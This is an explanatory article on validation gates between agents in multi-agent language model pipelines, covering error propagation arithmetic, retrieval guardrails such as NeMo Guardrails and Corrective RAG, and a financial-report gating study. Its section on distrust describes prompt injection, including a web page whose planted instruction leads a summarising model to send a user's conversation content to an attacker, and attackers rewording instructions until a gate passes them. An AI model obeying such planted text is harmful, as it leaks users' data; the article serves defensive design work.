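# Checking outputs between the steps of multi-agent language model pipelines

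## How agent pipelines pass on errors, and what a gate does

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Many systems now call such a model several times for one task, with one call to gather material, another to analyse it and a third to write up the result. These systems are called pipelines because the output of one call becomes input to another. Each step is an agent, which is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine. A handoff is the point where one agent's output goes to the next.

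Splitting a task into steps makes each model call easier, but it also lets errors pass from one step to the next. Language models hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements that are false or that their sources don't support, and these read just like accurate ones. In a single exchange, a person reads the statement and may notice the error, but in a pipeline the next reader is usually another model, which builds on it.

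Developers can use an end check, which applies only to the pipeline's final output, or put gates at the handoffs between steps. At a gate, the result of the check determines whether the output is passed on, corrected or sent back for another attempt, or whether the run stops. Gates add more checks, so developers need a better reason to use them than that checking is generally good.

### What each agent receives

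In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that writes financial analyses. The researcher extracts figures from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from the researcher's text. The writer turns the analyst's text into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks that narrative for internal consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents, confidence scores, or provenance (a record of the source or step that a piece of content came from).

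In the paper's example, the researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong number to compute a year-on-year rise of 8.3%, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer finds the text coherent and approves it. Every agent after the researcher follows its instructions, yet the approved text contains the wrong figure, along with a trend and an explanation based on it.

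A reviewer that has only the text itself to check against can find contradictions, but it can't detect a false claim that is consistent with the rest of the text.

The problem also occurs outside finance. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), a survey of security in agent systems, examines workflows in which the developer fixes the order of the steps. Each step has only its own few tools, which limits what any one agent can do. But any data that enters at the first step still passes automatically to the later ones, and each step treats the previous step's output as trusted context.

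### Two reasons for distrust

Generated text may be wrong, as the Boeing figure was, or it may carry instructions that an attacker planted. Prompt injection is the placing of text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker can hide a command in a web page, and a model that summarises the page may obey the command or copy it into the summary, which the next agent reads.

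OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a software security foundation's ranked list of risks, describes such a case. A user asks for a summary of an article, and the page contains an instruction to collect sensitive content from the user's conversation. If nothing checks the model's output, the model can then send that content to the attacker's server. The entry advises developers to treat the model like any other user of the system and to validate its responses before they reach other components. It also distinguishes this problem from overreliance on the accuracy of what a model writes. The list's current edition, from OWASP (2026), still treats misinformation and improper output handling as separate risks, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. A companion list for agents, from OWASP (2025), likewise has separate entries for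 spoofed messages between agents and for false signals that cascade through automated pipelines.

A gate that tests only for false statements can miss an attack. Suppose a gate compares a summary with the page it summarises. If the page contains a hostile instruction and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful and the gate lets it through. The share of ordinary mistakes a gate stops is also a poor guide to its performance against attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version passes. Several of OWASP's remedies therefore restrict what the text can do, whether or not it is true. For instance, parameterised queries prevent a database from running generated text as a command.

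### The parts of a gate

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers published in December 2024, describes a pattern called prompt chaining, in which each model call processes the output of the previous one. Developers can add programmatic checks on any intermediate step, and the guide's diagram labels such a check "gate". In one example, a model writes an outline, and a check establishes whether the outline meets certain criteria before the model writes the document. The guide leaves developers to decide what to check.

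Any gate has five parts: the output being checked, a reference, a test that compares the two, a verdict, and a response to the verdict. In the outline example, the reference might be a list of required headings and the test a few lines of code. In Singh and Pawar's more elaborate gates, the output is an agent's text and the reference is a set of known figures from the filings. The test is a program, with no language model in it, that matches numbers to within 2%, so a rounded $71 billion still counts as $71.2 billion. Each number gets its own verdict, rather than the text as a whole. When a number fails, the gate attaches a note with the right value and sends the text on.

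The reference that a gate checks against can be a set of conditions or a test instead of a document. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend contracts between steps, with a precondition that the input must meet and a postcondition that the output must meet. One of their examples restricts a generated database query to the command that reads data. This gate cannot check whether the query answers the question, but it stops a query that would delete the table, whether a mistake or an attacker produced it. In programming, automated tests can serve as the reference, though Anthropic adds that people still need to check that a solution fits the wider system.

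When there is no source, rule or test to check an output against, developers often use a judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. Anthropic describes a loop in which one model call writes, another evaluates and the first revises, and recommends it when the evaluation criteria are clear. A judge without a reference is a weaker check than a program with one, partly because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

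A gate's response to a failed check needs as much thought as the check itself. The gate can correct an output only if the reference it checks against contains the right answer. A retry needs only the verdict, but it takes another model call and helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. Stopping the run keeps the error from reaching later steps, but the run produces no final result. Asking a person is slow, but it suits actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's guide mentions pauses for human feedback and a maximum number of iterations, which prevents endless retries.

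Two numbers describe how well the test works: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the gate stops, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs it stops. A stricter test usually raises both. For example, with a tolerance of zero, Singh and Pawar's program would catch smaller errors but also reject every harmless rounding.

### The arithmetic of a five-step chain

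If a step succeeds with probability p, a chain of t such steps succeeds with probability p multiplied by itself t times. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the assumptions behind this formula: every step has the same accuracy, steps fail independently of one another, and no later step repairs an earlier error. Five steps that are each right 90% of the time then give

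0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

so about four final outputs in ten are wrong.

A gate after every step might catch 80% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of right ones, with each rejection triggering a retry. Of 1,000 outputs at one step, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The gate passes 855 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 125. Of the 875 that pass, 97.7% are right. If every retry is as good as a first attempt, that share stays the same however many attempts a step needs, and the five-step chain is right about 89% of the time. By the same formula, the length at which a chain becomes more likely to fail than to succeed rises from 7 steps without gates to about 30 with them.

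Of the 125 outputs the gate sent back, 45 were correct. So 36% of its rejections were mistaken, even though it rejected only 5% of correct outputs, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. A published "false positive rate" may refer to either percentage. Singh and Pawar report a rate of 0.4%, which is the share of interventions that were mistaken (1 of 266), so it should be compared with the 36%, not the 5%.

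A check at the end of the pipeline with the same two rates does almost as well. Of 1,000 complete runs, 590 are right and 410 are wrong. The check passes 561 of the right ones and 82 of the wrong ones, so about 87% of the runs it passes are right. The difference is that repairing a rejected run means running all five steps again.

| Design | Accepted outputs that are right | Model calls per accepted output | Checks per accepted output |
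|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59% | 5 | 0 |
| Gate after every step | 89% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| End check, whole chain rerun | 87% | 7.8 | 1.6 |

A gain of two percentage points in accuracy would hardly justify five gates. The justification has to depend on how much work it takes to fix errors and whether they become harder to catch as they pass through later steps.

Whether gates or an end check uses less compute depends on how much each check uses. Singh and Pawar's three gates together added about 0.9 seconds to a run in which each agent took 3 to 5 seconds. When checks are that fast, gates clearly use less. If each check is a model call that uses as much compute as a step, gates take 11.4 calls in total and an end check takes 9.3. They break even when a check uses about half as much compute as a step. Gates compare better in longer chains. With ten steps, gates give 79% accuracy for 11.4 model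 calls plus as many checks, while the end check gives 72% for 21.7 model calls and about two checks.

The table also assumes that the end check catches 80% of failures, the same as a gate. The Boeing example suggests it may catch fewer, because the error becomes harder to detect. At the first handoff, the wrong figure is a number that a program can compare with the filing. In the final text, it has become a growth rate and a remark about supply chains. Singh and Pawar measured a decline in catch rates from stage to stage in their pipeline. If the end check catches only half of the failures, the accuracy of the outputs it passes falls from 87% to 73%.

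### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats each retry as independent of earlier attempts, which is probably its weakest point. A step may fail because the question is ambiguous or a source is missing, and then a retry fails too. In the extreme case, the model fails on the same 10% of tasks every time, and each wrong output has a one-in-five chance of passing the gate. With unlimited retries, a wrong output eventually passes for each of these tasks, so 90% of the step's outputs are right, the same as without a gate. With a limit of one retry, about 96% of the outputs that pass are right, but between 6% and 7% of tasks end without an output.

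Errors in earlier steps can also make later steps more likely to fail. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum over many turns, a task that needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. They planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided it. In the experiment, each model read its own history. An agent that starts with a clean context would be exposed to earlier errors only through what the previous agent passes to it, which is a reason to remove errors from that output first.

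Accuracy also varies with the kind of work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scores three components of a repeated task separately. As the episode went on, the model became more likely to make errors in recognising duplicates, while its processing of the current item stayed roughly stable. It made no errors on a counter it had to update at every step until the experimenters injected extra context. A single figure of 90% for every step would hide these differences and the handoff where a gate would help most.

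Evidence from complete systems gives limited support for a checkpoint partway through. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of models, tasks and designs. In one design, the system simply joined the agents' outputs together. In another, an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work and merges the results, reviewed them first. The paper estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures from the volume of text the agents generated. This estimate was 17.2 without the orchestrator and 4.4 with it. The effect on finished tasks was far smaller, with multi-agent systems failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

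The orchestrator also divides up the work, so the comparison does not isolate the value of checking. Results varied with the task. On financial analysis, the orchestrated design scored 81% higher than a single agent, and the unchecked design scored 57% higher. On a planning task, both did worse than a single agent, by 50% and 70% respectively. But on command-line tasks, with only 20 problems per configuration, the orchestrated design scored 19% lower than the single agent, and the unchecked design scored 2% higher.

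## Guardrails on retrieved documents as the model for the gates

The mixed results from complete systems don't settle how to build a gate that is worth adding. Gates can be modeled on the filters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where developers already screen text before a language model reads it. In RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for text that bears on a question and adds it to the model's input, so the model doesn't have to answer from memory. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides the process into four steps. The program cuts each document into chunks, retrieves the chunks closest to the question, and ranks them again to keep the most relevant. The model then writes an answer from those chunks.

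*Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows the effect with a company chatbot. An employee asks how many vacation days they have per year. Without documents, the model answers that full-time employees get up to two weeks. With a passage from the company's handbook in its input, it correctly answers 20 days.

The second answer depends on the quality of the passage, though. The search may miss the right text or return something only loosely related. A web page may contain a planted instruction, and an internal document may contain data that the user has no right to see. A retrieval guardrail checks retrieved passages before they enter the model's context.

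### From search result to checked passage

A complete retrieval guardrail first scores each passage for relevance to the question. It then scans the text for instructions aimed at the model and for sensitive data such as card numbers. Depending on the results, it drops the passage, masks the sensitive parts, trims it to the useful sentences, or runs another search.

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, supports such checks. Its checks, called rails, apply at five points: the user's input, the flow of the conversation, the retrieved chunks, the tool calls and the model's output. A retrieval rail runs after the search and can either alter a chunk or reject it, which keeps it out of the model's input.

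NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* describes a rail of this kind for sensitive data. The developer lists the kinds of data to look for, such as names and email addresses, and chooses whether the rail detects or masks them. Presidio, the detection tool behind the rail, gives each suspected item a confidence score, and the rail ignores items that score below a threshold (0.2 by default). A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real names. Masking keeps the passage usable, since a model can still explain a pay rule from a document whose employee names are blanked out.

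Scanning for instructions is harder, because an instruction has no fixed format. NeMo Guardrails includes injection detection, and *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework whose guardrails cover prompt injection. But in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) judges that neither sanitising retrieved text nor marking it off from the rest of the input is a reliable defence yet. Some designs therefore isolate untrusted text in a separate model.

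A rail for sensitive data cannot check whether a passage is true. In the example settings in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the fact check is an output rail, which runs after the model has answered. That check can use the retrieved passages as its reference, so the same passages are first checked themselves and then used to check the answer.

Retrieval rails are also less common than input and output rails, which are the most common types according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. The library has two engines, and the one that NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes as built for speed doesn't run retrieval rails.

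### Scoring relevance and searching again

Corrective RAG, an influential design from 2024, covers the steps that NVIDIA's sensitive-data rail leaves out. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small model, the evaluator, to score how relevant a passage is to a question. The search usually returns ten passages per question, and the evaluator scores each one separately on a scale from −1 to 1. Two thresholds turn the scores into one of three verdicts. If s is the highest score among the passages, the thresholds for PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, give

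- Correct, if s is above 0.59
- Incorrect, if s is below −0.99
- Ambiguous, if s lies in between.

The verdict therefore depends only on the highest-scoring passage. One passage that looks relevant is enough for "Correct", and "Incorrect" requires every passage to score almost as low as the scale allows.

After a "Correct" verdict, the system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, discards the irrelevant ones and joins the rest. After "Incorrect", it discards the passages, turns the question into keywords and searches the web, giving priority to authoritative sites such as Wikipedia. It then filters the web text strip by strip in the same way. After "Ambiguous", the model receives both the filtered passages and the filtered web text.

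With Llama 2 writing the answers, accuracy on PopQA rose from 50.5% with ordinary RAG to 54.9%. The time to generate an answer rose from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds, by a rough estimate that excludes the search itself. Yan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed one at a time. Removing any one of the three verdicts left accuracy between 53.2% and 54.4%, but removing the filtering of strips lowered it to 49.8%, slightly below ordinary RAG. Most of the benefit thus came from removing irrelevant sentences inside passages, which is a reason for a gate to check single claims as well as whole outputs.

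*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system from free components and kept the original evaluator. In a single run on 1,385 PopQA questions, the rebuilt system answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for a baseline that passed along the top search result without checking it. Accuracy for each of the evaluator's verdicts is more informative about the evaluator than overall accuracy.

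| Verdict on the passages | Share of questions | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

A "Correct" verdict was a useful sign, but more than a fifth of the answers that followed it were wrong. The system did worst on questions about a person's religion, answering only 2 of 40 correctly even though the evaluator judged the passages "Correct" more often than not. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were probably about the right person but didn't contain the answer.

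An analysis of which words drove the scores supports the same conclusion. In the nine examples Yalavarthi examined, the evaluator mostly matched names in the question with names in the passage. A passage that correctly named the director of *Titanic* scored low, perhaps because film titles were rare in the training data. On a set of school science questions, which seldom mention named people, the evaluator returned "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time. Yalavarthi had not adjusted the thresholds for science, which may explain part of the failure. Still, a test that works on one kind of text can be nearly useless on another, and the steps of a pipeline pass many kinds of text to each other.

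The evidence for searching again is mixed. Yan and colleagues found that adding web results to every question, without an evaluator, gave 52.2% accuracy, so selecting results helped beyond supplying more text. In the reproduction, a Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the "Ambiguous" questions from 19.3% to 23.0%. But overall accuracy with the search was 53.2%, lower than without it, and the reproduction paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

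### Extra text can change a checker's verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured a further weakness of guardrails that are themselves language models. The study tested five models that classify text as safe or unsafe: three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this job, and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, given a suitable prompt. These guardrails judge a user's query or a model's answer, not the retrieved documents, but in some systems the text they read includes those documents.

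The experiment compared each guardrail's verdicts on the same material with and without documents. The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets and added to each the five passages returned by a keyword search of Wikipedia. The passages were harmless and had no bearing on whether the query was harmful, so a robust guardrail should have given the same verdict both times. In the second half of the experiment, eight models answered the queries, and the guardrails judged about 54,000 answers, again with and without the passages.

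Verdicts on the queries changed in 10.9% of cases on average, with individual guardrails ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of these changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Verdicts on the answers changed in 8.4% of cases. She and colleagues checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the changes, and adding more passages changed few further verdicts. Random Wikipedia passages also changed verdicts, although relevant ones did so somewhat more often for most guardrails. When the queries were safe, about 14% of the verdicts changed, mostly from wrong to right. These results suggest that encyclopedic text pushes a guardrail towards "safe" whatever the query, which corrects verdicts that were too strict but can also make the guardrail miss dangerous queries.

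Two simple remedies did little. When the larger GPT-oss model reasoned more before each verdict, it changed its verdict about 0.5 percentage points less often on queries and 1.5 points less often on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five guardrails that checked queries, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

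The study is about safety rather than accuracy, and newer guardrails may be steadier. Its lesson for gates is that a judge needs the reference to assess an agent's output, but the rest of the conversation may shift its verdict for no good reason. A program that compares numbers doesn't have this problem. Developers can measure the effect in their own systems, without labeling the right answers, by running the judge on the same outputs with and without the surrounding text and counting the verdicts that change.

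### An agent's output in the passage's place

A developer can turn a retrieval guardrail into a gate by replacing the retrieved passage with an earlier agent's output and the model that answers the question with the next agent. Each part of the guardrail then has a counterpart in the gate.

| Part of the check | Retrieval guardrail | Gate at a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Text under check | A retrieved passage | The previous agent's output |
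| Reference | The question, or a list of data types | The next step's task, a source document, a rule or a test |
| Test | Relevance score or pattern search | Comparison with the reference, by a program or a judge |
| Verdict | One per passage or strip | One per output or claim |
| Response | Drop, mask, rewrite or search again | Correct, remove a claim, retry, ask a person or stop |

Retrieved documents and the outputs of earlier steps are alike in two ways. The current step didn't write either, so only a check gives grounds for trusting them. Both are also complete before the next model call begins, so a program can inspect and change them first. Singh and Pawar adapt retrieval guardrails in this way in their numeric gates for financial reports.

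Security research supports treating model output and retrieved documents alike. Dehghantanha describes a language model as an untrusted source of code, whose output a system must validate before running it. Web pages, uploaded files and emails likewise count as hostile when they enter a model's context. A vetted collection with controlled access is the exception. But an agent that reads only vetted documents can still misread them, so its output should not be trusted just because the documents are.

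Existing tools need little change to work at a handoff. According to NVIDIA's chatbot guide, developers can run the search themselves and pass in the result as plain text, so the text could also come from another agent. NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure* also lists rails that check a model's tool calls before they run and the results of those calls before the model uses them. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes enforcing the library's rails on agents' tool calls at a shared gateway, so that developers define each rail only once.

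Some checks designed for retrieved documents work unchanged on agents' outputs. A pattern search for card numbers, for example, works equally well on a retrieved passage and on an agent's summary. But the relevance score, which is central to Corrective RAG, transfers poorly.

### What a passage has that an output lacks

A retrieved passage usually has a title and an address, and often a date and an author, so a guardrail can accept or reject it based on its source. Corrective RAG filters this way when it gives priority to Wikipedia pages. Anyone who doubts a quotation can also fetch the page again and check. An agent's output, by contrast, exists only in the run that produced it, and running the agent again produces a new text.

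When the first collection has nothing useful, Corrective RAG searches another and may find new evidence. But a retry usually sends the same input to the same model, so it can't supply a figure missing from that input.

Developers can also prepare documents in advance. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications using Amazon Bedrock* describes masking private data in documents ahead of time, or limiting what the search returns according to the user's role. An agent's output doesn't exist until the pipeline runs, so developers can't clean it in advance, and every check on it adds to the running time.

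Agents also transform what they read, whereas a retrieval system delivers the words of the source, perhaps shortened. The analyst in Singh and Pawar's pipeline calculates growth rates from figures in a filing. A gate that searches the filing for a growth rate would reject a correct one that isn't stated there. To check the rate, the gate needs both original figures and has to repeat the calculation. A summary or an explanation may involve no calculation, so the gate has to check whether the source supports the statement, which usually takes a judge.

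Relevance tests are much less useful for generated text than for retrieved documents, because generated text is nearly always on topic. A search engine can return a page about the wrong company, and a relevance test catches that. But an agent writing about Boeing will use the right names and vocabulary even when its figures are wrong, so an evaluator that mostly matches names would accept the text anyway.

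Suppose a relevance test passes 99% of correct outputs and 98% of wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the test passes 891 of them along with 98 wrong ones, so the share of correct outputs rises only from 90% to 90.1%. The same problem arose even with real documents on the religion questions in Yalavarthi's study. A gate has to test whether a claim has support, and a high relevance score is weak evidence of that.

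The evaluator in Corrective RAG is a separate model of 0.77 billion parameters, which Yan and colleagues trained only to assess search results. It assessed them correctly 84.3% of the time, while ChatGPT managed between 58.0% and 64.7% depending on the prompt. Any current model would probably do better than the ChatGPT of that period, so the gap is out of date. But it still matters that the evaluator had no part in writing the passages. In an agent pipeline, developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, as both writer and judge. Guardrails built on language models share the weaknesses of the models they protect, as She and colleagues note.

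Such correlated errors can undo much of a gate's benefit. If half of the writer's errors are ones the judge also tends to make, and the judge catches only 20% of those, its overall catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. With the other figures unchanged, the five-step chain with a gate after every step is then right about 75% of the time, down from 89%.

The last difference is that a retrieval guardrail chooses among several passages, so losing one rarely matters, while a pipeline step normally produces only one output. If a guardrail wrongly drops 5% of useful passages and a question has three of them, it loses all three about once in 8,000 questions, assuming that the mistakes are independent. If a gate wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs at each of five steps, about 23% of otherwise faultless runs have at least one output rejected.

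If the gate drops the output, the next agent may stop, or it may fill in the missing information from memory, which is worse because the result looks normal. In Yalavarthi's reproduction, when the evaluator rejected every passage, the model answered from memory. It was right on 73% of the questions about countries but on none of those about authors, composers and directors. A gate therefore has to retry, stop the run or pass on a note that the information is missing, with an instruction not to guess.

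Dropping works better for parts of an output. A gate can remove one unsupported sentence and keep the rest, much as Corrective RAG discards strips. Dropping an agent's whole output can also work when several agents run in parallel, because the orchestrator can merge the remaining contributions.

### Carrying sources across the handoff

Several of these differences arise because ordinary text loses its sources at the first handoff. A pipeline can preserve the sources by attaching a provenance record to each claim. For a number taken from a document, the record would hold the document's identifier and version, the location in the document, the value as printed and the name of the step that extracted it. For a calculated value, it would hold the formula and the records of the inputs.

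In the Boeing example, the researcher's $71.2 billion would arrive with a pointer to a line in the filing. A program at the first handoff could open the filing, find $63.1 billion and correct the figure. If the error got past this check, a later gate could still use the growth rate's record to find its inputs and repeat the calculation. The writer's remark about supply chain disruptions would have no record, so a gate could remove it or mark it as unsupported.

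Provenance identifies the passage behind a claim, so a later gate can look at the evidence again. It also lets a gate apply rules about sources, such as accepting revenue figures only from official filings. An agent's summary of an open web page can keep the page's untrusted label, so that a later step doesn't treat it as vetted. If developers learn after the run that a document was wrong, they can find every claim that depends on it.

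The records are useful only if they are correct, and a model that invents a figure can also invent a citation. It is safer for the search program to attach an identifier to each passage it returns. The agents copy the identifiers, and the gate rejects any that the search program never issued. The gate can then check that the quoted words or numbers appear in the cited passage. Both checks are simple comparisons that don't require a language model.

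Checking whether the passage supports the claim is harder. For example, a claim about a person's religion may cite a real page about the right person that doesn't mention their religion. A program can often check figures by comparing the name, year and unit as well as the number. Interpretations and causes need a judge model or a person, and the judge model may share the writer's errors. But comparing a single claim with a short passage is a much narrower task than deciding whether a whole report seems sound.

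A provenance record can shorten the repair after a gate rejects an output. If the record identifies which input was wrong, the gate can rerun only the step that produced that input. The record can't replace the rejected output, and it doesn't make a malicious source safe, since a planted instruction can carry an accurate citation.

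## A financial report pipeline checked at each handoff

The four agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline pass each other plain text without provenance records, so a gate between them has to find wrong numbers in ordinary sentences. Their study compares such gates with an end check on the same questions. This gives some evidence on whether errors become harder to catch as they move along a pipeline, which the arithmetic of the five-step chain left open.

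The questions come from FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions about US companies' filings, with expert answers. Singh and Pawar dropped ten questions that gave them no numbers to alter, and a model rewrote the rest as longer analytical tasks. After the researcher agent wrote its text, a program altered two or three of the numbers and passed the text to the analyst. The program moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. This produced 346 errors across the 140 questions, each with a known original value.

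### The Boeing figure at each stage

The Boeing error starts as a single number, $71.2 billion, which anyone can check against the relevant line in the company's accounts. Boeing (2023) reported total costs of $63.106 billion for 2022 and $59.269 billion for 2021. Checking the analyst's figure of an 8.3% rise requires both years' costs, and the accounts have no line against which to check the writer's remark about supply chains.

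The numbers in this example are inconsistent, however. Boeing's costs rose by 6.5%, but a rise to the false figure of $71.2 billion would have been 20%. That figure is also only 12.8% above the true one, while the experiment altered dollar amounts by at least 15%. So the example is probably an illustration, not a record of one of the runs.

The mismatch does suggest some easy checks. A program that had only the 2021 figure could have shown that $71.2 billion and 8.3% can't both be right. Boeing's 2022 revenue was $66.6 billion, so the false figure would have put costs above revenue, and a reviewer with both numbers could at least have questioned that.

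### How detection fell along the chain

In their first experiment, Singh and Pawar let the errors run through the whole pipeline and counted how many two checkers found in each agent's text. One checker was a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had to flag anything suspicious without seeing the source documents. The other was a program that compared numbers with known values, allowing a 1% difference.

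| Text under check | Judge | Program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of each checker's decline came at the analyst step, which turns plain figures into changes and ratios. The reviewer step made little difference because it mostly edits.

Singh and Pawar's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that each transformation almost irreversibly destroys the information a checker needs. At least one checker found 244 of the 346 errors at every stage, and the program still flagged two thirds of all errors in the final text. Both checkers missed another 23 errors at one stage, but at least one checker found them again at a later stage, which could not happen if the loss were permanent. Singh and Pawar also describe every error as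 detectable at the start, although both checkers missed 2.3% of them there.

Part of the decline may simply be due to errors dropping out of the text, since the writer's narrative is too short to include every figure. In a later experiment, Singh and Pawar tracked how many of the altered values still appeared at each stage. Without any gate, the share fell from 96.8% in the researcher's text to 60.7% in the final one. A checker can't find an error that is no longer in the text, so a detection rate calculated over all 346 errors falls even if the remaining ones are as easy to find as before.

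If 60.7% of the errors had also remained in the first experiment, the judge would have flagged about 84% of those left in the final text, compared with 74% at the start. This estimate is rough because the two experiments ran on different models, and the program's 67.1% suggests that somewhat more errors remained in the first one. Still, the judge's drop from 72.0% to 50.9% can't be due entirely to errors becoming harder to see.

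The count can also miss errors, because it apparently treats an error as present only when the altered number itself appears, within 2%. If the analyst calculates a growth rate from a wrong cost and the writer then mentions only the growth rate, the report is still wrong but the error counts as gone. The study therefore measures how long a planted number stays in the pipeline much better than it measures what later agents derive from that number.

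A stronger judge helps up to a point. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see, to four other models. Detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model. All four found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts. Without the filing, a judge can only assess whether a number is plausible, and a cost of $71.2 billion is plausible for a company of Boeing's size. Newer models would probably score higher but have the same problem. The paper also doesn't report how often the judges rejected correct text, so a high score may partly reflect a tendency to flag everything.

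### An end check that could not repair

The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three designs. The first had no check. The second ran a number-matching program on the reviewer's final output. The third ran the same program at each of the three handoffs and attached notes about wrong figures for the next agent to use.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
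|---|---|---|---|
| Errors still in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates had a large effect. Of the 210 errors that survived in the unchecked pipeline, 163 were gone from the gated one, and only 9 errors survived with gates but not without. (The paper's appendix has the labels on these two counts the wrong way round.)

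Singh and Pawar credit the timing of the checks, but their experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of correction. The gates came earlier than the end check and could also correct errors. The end check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it and nothing sent the report back. It therefore couldn't lower the number of surviving errors, and the gap between 60.7% and 58.4%, which amounts to eight errors, is most likely variation between runs. The paper's five significance tests rule out chance as an explanation for the gates' advantage, but they don't show what caused it.

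A fairer end check would pass its findings to one more model call, or to a program that corrects the figures. The gates' catch rates give a rough idea of how well such a check might work.

| Gate after the | Errors still in the text | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 44% |

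Singh and Pawar report the share of all 346 errors that each gate caught, which falls steeply from one gate to the next. The last column gives each gate's catches as a share of the errors still in the text. By that measure, the gate after the analyst did almost as well as the one after the researcher. The gate after the writer did worse, but it was checking for errors the earlier gates had missed, which probably included the hardest cases.

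If an end check caught 44% of the errors in an unchecked final text and every catch led to a repair, 34% of all errors would survive. If it caught 74%, 16% would survive, the same as with gates. On these assumptions, the advantage of checking early is between 0 and 18 percentage points, well short of the 42 points the paper reports.

Correcting an error early can also prevent later errors that depend on it, a benefit this experiment doesn't measure. Replacing $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion in the finished report would leave the wrong growth rate and the remark about supply chains in place. Giving the analyst the right cost could prevent both. I expect this to matter more in practice than the catch rates, but showing it would require counting wrong derived figures as well as planted ones.

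### What the gates compare numbers with

Whether a real system could reach these catch rates depends on its reference. Singh and Pawar list three reference sources for the program in the first experiment: the FinanceBench answers, the evidence passages that come with them, and the researcher agent's unaltered text. They mention only "reference values" for the gates in the main experiment.

A deployed pipeline has no answer key. It also has no clean copy of the researcher's text, because a real error is in that text from the moment the agent writes it. A gate that used the clean copy would accept any real mistake the researcher made, since the mistake would be part of the reference.

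*Bad Genius* (2026), a study of the software around agents, reports that FinanceBench supplies a reference answer, a justification and the pages containing the evidence for each question. In deployment, a gate would have to find those pages itself. *AgenticRAG* (2026), a paper on searching company documents, reports that the filings behind the questions average 143 pages.

Searching a whole filing for a matching number would not work, because a long document contains so many numbers that a wrong one can match by chance. If a filing holds 100 dollar amounts, scattered at random on a logarithmic scale between $100 million and $100 billion, a wrong amount from the same range has a 44% chance of falling within 2% of one of them. With 200 amounts, the chance is 69%. The gate therefore has to check which item, year and unit a number refers to. Boeing's results, for example, list total costs for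 two full years and two final quarters. A gate that accepted any figure on that line would accept $59.3 billion as the cost for 2022, even though that figure is from a different column.

In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested a checker that used only information a deployed system would have. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about recent filings, and each question came with three pages of text. A model had to return the figure, its scale, the page and a word-for-word quotation containing the figure, or answer that the figure wasn't there. The checker verified that the answer had the right format, that the model had been shown the cited page, that the quotation appeared on that page and that the figure appeared in the quotation.

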